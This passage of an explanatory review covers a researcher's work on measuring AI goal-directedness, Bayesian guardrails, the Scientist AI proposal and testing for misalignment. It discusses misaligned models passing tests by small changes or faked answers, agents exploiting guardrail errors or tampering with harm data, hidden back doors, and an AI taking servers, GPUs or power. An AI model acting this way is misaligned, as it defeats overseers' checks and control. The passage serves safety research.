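Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so both produce the same family of model policies. Searching over all functions of M therefore does at least as well as searching over all functions of T. So an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow, and an evaluator doesn't need to watch for the whole week. This only holds if M carries all of the influence. The mouse scores 0 towards its final square alone, because it wants to be on the left only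 when the cheese is there. If M also includes the position of the cheese, the score is at least 0.19.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and his coauthors give an algorithm for Markov decision processes, in which a system sees the current state, acts, and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. The algorithm starts with some β and builds a model policy for the whole task by working backwards from the last step, valuing each action by its immediate reward plus the reward the model policy could expect afterwards. It then raises β if the real system earns more than the model and lowers β if the system earns less. When the two earn the same, the prediction is as good as it can get. For the 80% mouse, the algorithm raises β from 0 until the model also earns 0.6.

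When the goal is unknown, the algorithm uses a small neural network as the utility function and adjusts it along with β. The algorithm can get stuck on a utility function that isn't the best, so it gives only a lower bound on goal-directedness.

The test environment, CliffWorld, is a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row, while a wind pushes it one square upwards 30% of the time. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. One experiment scored optimal policies for goals of one to four squares. The other replaced a share of an optimal policy's actions with random ones.

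| Policy | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.091 |

MacDermott and his co-authors report that known-utility MEG generally falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for the goal. The score does rise from three squares to four. Unknown-utility MEG stays between 32 and 36. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares even when the goal is large, so a narrower goal predicts it better than the true reward does.

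With a one-square goal, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. A search over many utility functions should score at least as high as the true reward if the network can represent that reward, so the search probably didn't find the best utility function here.

The steep drop in the second experiment is harder to explain. A policy that acts at random only 10% of the time is still mostly purposeful, yet it scores 2.4 towards the true reward and 26.1 towards the best reward the network found. Probably a few random steps beside the cliff lose so much reward that the algorithm has to set a low β, which makes it predict near-random movement everywhere else too. If so, known-utility MEG can badly underrate a capable agent that makes rare mistakes with large penalties.

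### What the score depends on

The score depends most on which variables the evaluator chooses. If the utility function may refer to a system's own actions and the situations in which it takes them, any deterministic policy gets the top score, because some function rewards exactly what the system does. This is why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If the evaluator leaves out the variable that the system is optimizing, the score can be misleadingly low, so a low score isn't evidence that the system has no goal.

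MEG also depends on the situations in which someone observes the system. The rock that happens to fit a pipe shows what MEG lost by giving up the interventions in *Discovering Agents*. If the rock's size is treated as a decision with four options, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock "chooses" that option every time and gets the maximum score. If the pipe instead comes in four widths, equally often, the same rock blocks it a quarter of the time, no better than chance, and scores 0. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that running MEG under interventions like this might separate real goals from accidental ones, but leaves that to future work. It also warns that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference sends them to different parts of the environment.

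Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that there are limits to what anyone could learn from an AI's behaviour in one setting. They assume that the AI makes the best choice according to its own world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where we observe it. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and patients then start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two world models fit everything observed so far but would lead the AI to choose opposite treatments for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the data show only that the AI's preference for one treatment over the other lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The more common the new condition was in the original setting, the more possibilities the data can rule out. The same limits apply to MEG when all its data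 come from one setting, however much data there is.

Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment to find out how much reward they would get, so recordings of behaviour are not enough. This is easy on a grid of forty squares, and the authors ran their experiments on a laptop, but they expect the computation may well be intractable for large problems.

### Is there anything to measure?

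Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MEG is their main target, and they use the mouse example to criticise it. In a grid with no cheese, moving at random is as good a way as any of seeking cheese. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, moving at random is an optimal way of collecting black holes. They fear that the definition makes a system goal-directed towards everything it can't influence.

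"Measuring Goal-Directedness" offers a possible answer to both cases. It proves that when every policy has the same expected utility, only the uniform guess is left and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this for the missing cheese, but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of zero for every behaviour means that nothing the mouse does is evidence of a goal. They are less sure about the black hole, since the mouse's move might still count as affecting its utility. The proof needs only equal expected utilities, so it covers that case as well.

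Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a margin. A defender of MEG could reply that goals which predict the same behaviour deserve the same score until someone finds a situation where their predictions differ. That is consistent with Dennett, but it gives an evaluator no way to pick the goal that will matter later.

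They also imagine two mice that move at the same moment, each observing the other's choice. The graph then contains a loop, which a causal Bayesian network can't have, and the computation needed for the game-theoretic methods that handle such cases grows exponentially. One could instead treat the second mouse as part of the environment and use MEG to score the first one alone. This works if the second mouse's behaviour stays fixed, but not if the two keep adapting to each other.

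The two sides are close on objectivity. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a score describes the fit between a system and the model someone uses for it, and a follower of Dennett can agree. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI whatever its goal, relies on measures of this kind and replies in roughly that way, saying that the measure makes the interpretation explicit, relative to named candidate goals. An evaluator can still check whether such a score is wrong about future behaviour.

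Other researchers are still looking for a definition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks mathematicians for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure them in AI systems. In the meantime, it points to time horizon, the difficulty of the tasks an AI completes about half the time, as a measure that tracks agency without defining a goal. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes an index of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, drawn partly from American case law, but leaves further validation for later.

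### Unable or unwilling?

Everitt, the last author of the MEG paper, went on to lead a project that criticised it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MEG confuse goal-directedness with ability. MacDermott wasn't among the authors. They ask how much of its ability a model uses:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_able] − E[R_random])

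R_π is what the model achieves, R_random is what random actions would achieve, and R_able is what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. The 80% mouse earns 0.6. If it can always smell where the cheese is, it could earn 1, so its GD is 0.6. If it can smell the right location only 80% of the time, 0.6 is the most it could earn, so its GD is 1.

MEG can handle the bad nose too, if the modeller adds a variable for what the mouse smells. A mouse that always follows its nose is then using the only optimal policy and gets the maximum score of 0.69. But MEG has no similar variable for poor planning or arithmetic, so the objection holds for those.

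Everitt and colleagues estimated ability by splitting tasks into parts and testing each part alone. The models stacked blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Their measurements of the blocks' heights were noisy, but they could measure as often as they liked. In one task, they had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The researchers recorded each model's errors when it only had to measure, then simulated which blocks it would have picked with errors of that size. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while random actions and passages from Wikipedia interfered.

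They tested eight models in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

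The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If it doesn't, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. The method also measures effort only towards the goal in the prompt, whereas MEG can search for a goal nobody specified, which worries safety researchers more. A forum post about the paper, *GDM paper*, adds that the test works only where performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole, and that the best models already scored above 95%. The test therefore has little room to show whether later models are more goal-directed.

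### Looking inside

A system may also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. MacDermott and his co-authors thought that looking inside a network might eventually reveal which variables its goals involve, and they hoped to apply MEG to its hidden states. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this can work, arguing that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A second classifier, given only the networks' weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned.

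Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success with a network's activity as it runs. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, and trained small classifiers called probes to recover the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered one. A measure based on behaviour alone would count those moves against the model's goal-directedness. Some of the matches may be luck, though, since in an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

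The model also tended to move towards keys it didn't need. When a grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. They haven't yet shown that the recovered maps guide its moves. When they altered the model's internal activity at a single layer, at the positions where they had read the maps, its choices didn't change.

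## How does he think harm from goal-directed AI could be prevented?

A developer can try to prevent harm from an AI without first working out its goals. One option is a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the risk of each action the AI proposes and can reject it. But the guardrail may be wrong about how the world works. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a way to limit the risk despite such errors. MacDermott was fourth of the seven authors, and the paper appeared at the machine learning conference UAI in 2025.

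They ask the reader to imagine a committee in which each member has a different theory of the world. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the member with the right theory is outvoted. Following whoever predicts the most harm is always safe, but then one member with an absurd theory could block everything. As a compromise, the proposed guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

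### How cautious does a guardrail have to be?

Each theory i starts with a probability P(i), its prior. As data comes in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

P(i | data) = P(i) · P_i(data) / Σ_j P(j) · P_j(data)

Here P_i(data) is the probability that theory i gave to what actually happened.

In the simplest case, every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. The true theory's posterior then approaches 1, so it eventually overtakes all the others. From then on, the guardrail can pick the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. That theory must predict at least as much harm as the true one, because otherwise the true theory, with its higher posterior, would have the higher product. The proof doesn't establish how much data this takes. It also doesn't cover an agent that is still learning, since the agent's changing behaviour changes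 the data it collects.

Without that assumption, the true theory may never have the highest posterior, but Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never drops below δ times its prior. For example, if the prior is 0.1 and we accept a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), the floor is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

To see why, take 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. This number starts at 10 and would have to reach 200 for the posterior to hit the floor. The paper proves that the number never rises on average, and compares it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the stock had more than a 1 in 20 chance of rising twentyfold, you could buy it, wait for the rise and make money on average. So the chance of the posterior hitting the floor is at most 1 in 20.

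The guardrail therefore has to use the highest probability of harm given by any theory with a posterior of at least 0.005. There is at least a 95% chance that the true theory always meets this threshold, in which case the guardrail never underestimates the risk. The paper's exact rule ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guarantee applies if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior.

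This can make the guardrail far too cautious. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 99.4% and puts the risk of an action at 0.1%, while another has a posterior of 0.6% and puts the risk at 90%. The weighted average is about 0.64%, so a guardrail that averaged the theories and rejected anything above 5% would allow the action. The cautious guardrail uses the 90% and rejects it. It will keep doing so until the second theory's posterior falls below the cutoff of 0.005, and up to 200 theories can be above that cutoff at once, each ruling out different actions. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so a careful designer has to guess low, which lets in more theories.

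### The exploding slot machine

MacDermott and his co-authors tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each 0 or 1, and a hidden list of the same kind determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each pull adds random noise. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and learns from its rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. This imitates cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

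They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls with each guardrail. With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes a little better or worse. A guardrail given the true theory allowed almost no explosions when its limit on risk was strict. With a limit of 10% per pull, explosions were common, since 25 pulls at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion.

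These results are discouraging for the cautious rule. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and at values that low the guardrail rejects nearly everything. The guarantee no longer applied at the settings where the agent could earn much. For actions with a true 50% risk, a high α usually led to an underestimate.

The authors list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are safe. The calculations are also a problem, because no computer can list every theory of the real world. Neural networks could approximate the posteriors, but an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit the networks' mistakes. The theory also assumes a source of data about harm, which the authors leave for future work to build.

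An agent might tamper with that source. As long as the records are accurate, the theory that harm has occurred and the theory that someone has recorded harm make the same predictions, so accurate data cannot distinguish them. If α is small enough, the guardrail continues to consider both theories. It can then reject the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

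### An AI without goals

A guardrail with goals of its own might let harmful actions through on purpose. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world. Bengio was the lead author, and the twelve others, including MacDermott, were listed alphabetically. Oliver Richardson, another co-author, notes on his page about the paper that he was especially involved in the part that defines agency, although goal-directedness is MacDermott's subject.

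A Scientist AI has two parts. The world model produces theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, each with a probability. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and uses those theories to estimate how likely the answer is to be true. The AI treats what people write as evidence to explain. If a seller writes that a car is in good condition, the car's condition could explain the sentence, but so could the seller's wish to sell it.

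Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have the first, very little of the second and none of the third. They propose three uses for it:

- **Research.** It would suggest the experiments most likely to settle which theory is right, and people would carry them out.
- **Guardrail.** It would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action breaks at least one of them, and reject the action if the chance is too high.
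- **Preparing for superintelligence.** It would help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An untrustworthy agent given this job might hide back doors in its designs.

In the short term, they plan to adapt an existing language model to serve as a guardrail. Later they want to train a system from scratch, because current models learn to imitate people and may pick up human goals.

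*Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* answers the worry that Scientist AI couldn't compete with agents by arguing that much of the benefit of AI, especially in science, doesn't require agency, and that anyone who builds agents anyway can use Scientist AI to check them. It also expresses the hope that countries would find it easier to agree on limits if they had a safer way to get the benefits. But it says that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so Scientist AI must not fall far behind. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper suggested that agents probably get more ability out of the same computing power. A system without goals might then need more computing power to cure cancer, for example, and the extra power could itself make goals more likely to emerge. The commenter wasn't sure that anyone could work out the net effect without experiments.

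The paper discusses several other ways goals could come back. A prediction can make itself true, as when a forecast changes an election, so even an honest predictor might have several correct answers to choose from. To avoid this, the paper proposes asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. A system rewarded for long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable, so the paper proposes training Scientist AI on a fixed set of data, with no reward for anything that happens afterwards. It would also start afresh with each question, with no memory in which to keep a plan.

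A theory in the world model might contain a hidden agenda. MacDermott and his co-authors reply that the prior favours short theories, so ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory 2¹⁰ (1,024) times less likely. This helps only if the agenda makes the theory longer, and they say the threat needs more research. They also accept that a user could build an agent by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what to do next and doing it. They propose guardrails, security and laws to counter this.

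The main critic in the same discussion liked the direction but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that rates chess moves becomes an agent as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. The critic also thought most of the safeguards would fail with superhuman systems. For example, several world models might fit all the data, and a very capable system could choose among them without anyone noticing.

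Someone who was apparently a co-author replied that the paper's arguments were Bengio's views and offered a different defence, saying that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes in the world and the longer it waits to measure them. The extremes are rewarding a system for a company's share price over several years and scoring each answer by itself, as with Scientist AI. Because an agent is trying to bring something about, its outputs depend on how people will respond to them, unlike a truthful predictor's.

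The critic agreed that there was a spectrum and that the proposals probably move systems towards the safer end. That is a good reason to expect Scientist AI to be less dangerous than an agent trained on outcomes, but it is far from enough to justify the paper's description of the system as "safe by design".

### Testing for misalignment

Developers will want to test any kind of AI before they use it. Writing as mattmacdermott in March 2025, MacDermott argued that a test for misalignment is much more useful for deciding whether to keep a finished model than for training one.

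Suppose only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass. Suppose the developer tries ideas at random and throws away every model that fails. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

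If the developer instead penalises failure during training, a misaligned model needs only that small change to pass, so it will probably stay misaligned, leaving the chance of alignment at about 10%. MacDermott presents this figure as a likely guess because it depends on how training changes the model, while the first figure follows from the set-up.

He compares this to giving £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to whoever can say the phrase in French, and the first person to see it looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but Bob has given people a reason to find a way to pass it without speaking French.

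MacDermott concedes that real developers use test results to choose what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random, so they can still end up with a model that passes the test without being aligned. He thinks this is much less of a problem than training on the test directly. He also accepts that the method does little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Combining several independent tests could help.

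One reader objected that alignment ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If none works, one misaligned model in ten still passes the test, so a developer who keeps trying will eventually accept one. The chance of getting an aligned model is then 10%, the same as without the test. MacDermott agreed that his method helps only when some ideas work and others don't. He added that even if alignment is easy, he doubts that literally every idea will work, so testing would still be useful.

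A longer response on the Alignment Forum defended training on some of these tests. It starts from the same rule:

odds of alignment after passing = (P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)) × odds of alignment before

MacDermott's method protects the first factor, how informative the test is. Training on the test may make it uninformative but still improve the second factor, the share of models that are aligned. If training raised that share from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than with MacDermott's 50%, even if every model then passed. The response suggests this could happen early in training, when a model is too weak to fake its answers and its values haven't settled.

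Retraining until a model passes is also expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so a developer would need five to six full training runs on average. The response recommends using good tests on trial runs to identify bad ideas, instead of repeatedly drawing from the same list. Its argument shows that "never train on the test" is too strong as a general rule, but it doesn't refute his example, which assumes that training on the test does nothing for alignment.

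### Will capable AIs pursue one goal everywhere?

How much a test can help depends on how many models are aligned to begin with. That depends partly on whether capable AIs tend to become consequentialists, meaning agents that choose whatever actions they expect to bring about a certain outcome. MacDermott debated this with Jeremy Gillen in *Context dependent consequentialism* (2024), which they published as an unfinished dialogue. Gillen thinks a highly capable AI will have long-term goals that stay the same in every context. MacDermott thinks it only needs to be able to work towards goals, and that its goals, if it has any, can vary with the situation. He thinks a system that always works towards one fixed goal is much more obviously dangerous than one whose goals vary in this way.

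Their main example is an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning project, which requires it to plan, test ideas and change course. It may also know how to break into a server and take more GPUs, the chips it runs its experiments on. MacDermott thinks it might never consider doing so, because a system doesn't necessarily use everything it knows when it plans. For example, a model could search many moves ahead in chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect.

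Gillen replied that research constantly requires noticing that you lack something and finding a way to get it, and that a system that learned this habit in thousands of situations would probably apply it to GPUs too. He also claimed that any really new project has more than ten steps that are further from the training data than getting GPUs. MacDermott said he couldn't refute this and needed to think about it.

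He later argued that what a model can recall often depends on how the question comes up. A language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but unable to say who her son is. Gillen answered that general strategies for finding missing information work whatever the information is.

MacDermott also imagined training a capable model never to use the letter "g" in its reasoning. It might then do less research on methods with a "g" in their names, even though avoiding them isn't one of its goals. Gillen agreed that training can create such habits, but expected a model to drop them when they interfered with a task. If a model doing research noticed that it never had certain kinds of ideas, he thought, it would try to fix that.

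Gillen makes the stronger argument about obstacles that arise during a task, since a system that couldn't get around them would be a poor researcher. But such a system wouldn't necessarily pursue the same goal outside the task, and most of the danger he describes depends on it doing so.

In April 2025, MacDermott also asked, in *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents*, whether instrumental convergence applies to agents driven by virtues. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different goals would seek the same means, such as power. He thinks some version of it is surely true of pure consequentialists. If you try to build an AI that maximises human flourishing and its goal comes out slightly wrong, the best way to achieve the wrong goal may still be to take over the world first. He asked whether there is any reason to expect that an AI built to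 want to be a loyal friend would also want to take over the world if its idea of loyalty came out slightly wrong. Such an AI could still plan for outcomes, for example when organising a birthday party, but only as part of being a good friend.

Several readers thought a virtue-driven AI would still have reason to seek power. One pointed out that power helps with almost anything, including virtue. An AI that wanted to treat others as equals could seize power and enforce equality on everyone. MacDermott answered that an agent might do the virtuous thing now without trying to maximise its future virtue. He thought both kinds of agent were conceivable, and said he perhaps needed to explain why we should expect a virtue-driven AI at all and which kind it would be.

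Another reader thought MacDermott had hidden most of the difficulty in the planning part. The reader argued that if we knew how to make a planner that reliably served a virtue, we could probably make one that reliably served us. The reader added that people will also want AIs to do very hard things, such as stopping other AIs from taking over, and that gaining power is often the easiest way to succeed at those tasks. MacDermott replied that the virtue might limit which actions the planner considers, but said it was up to him to explain in more detail how such an agent would work.
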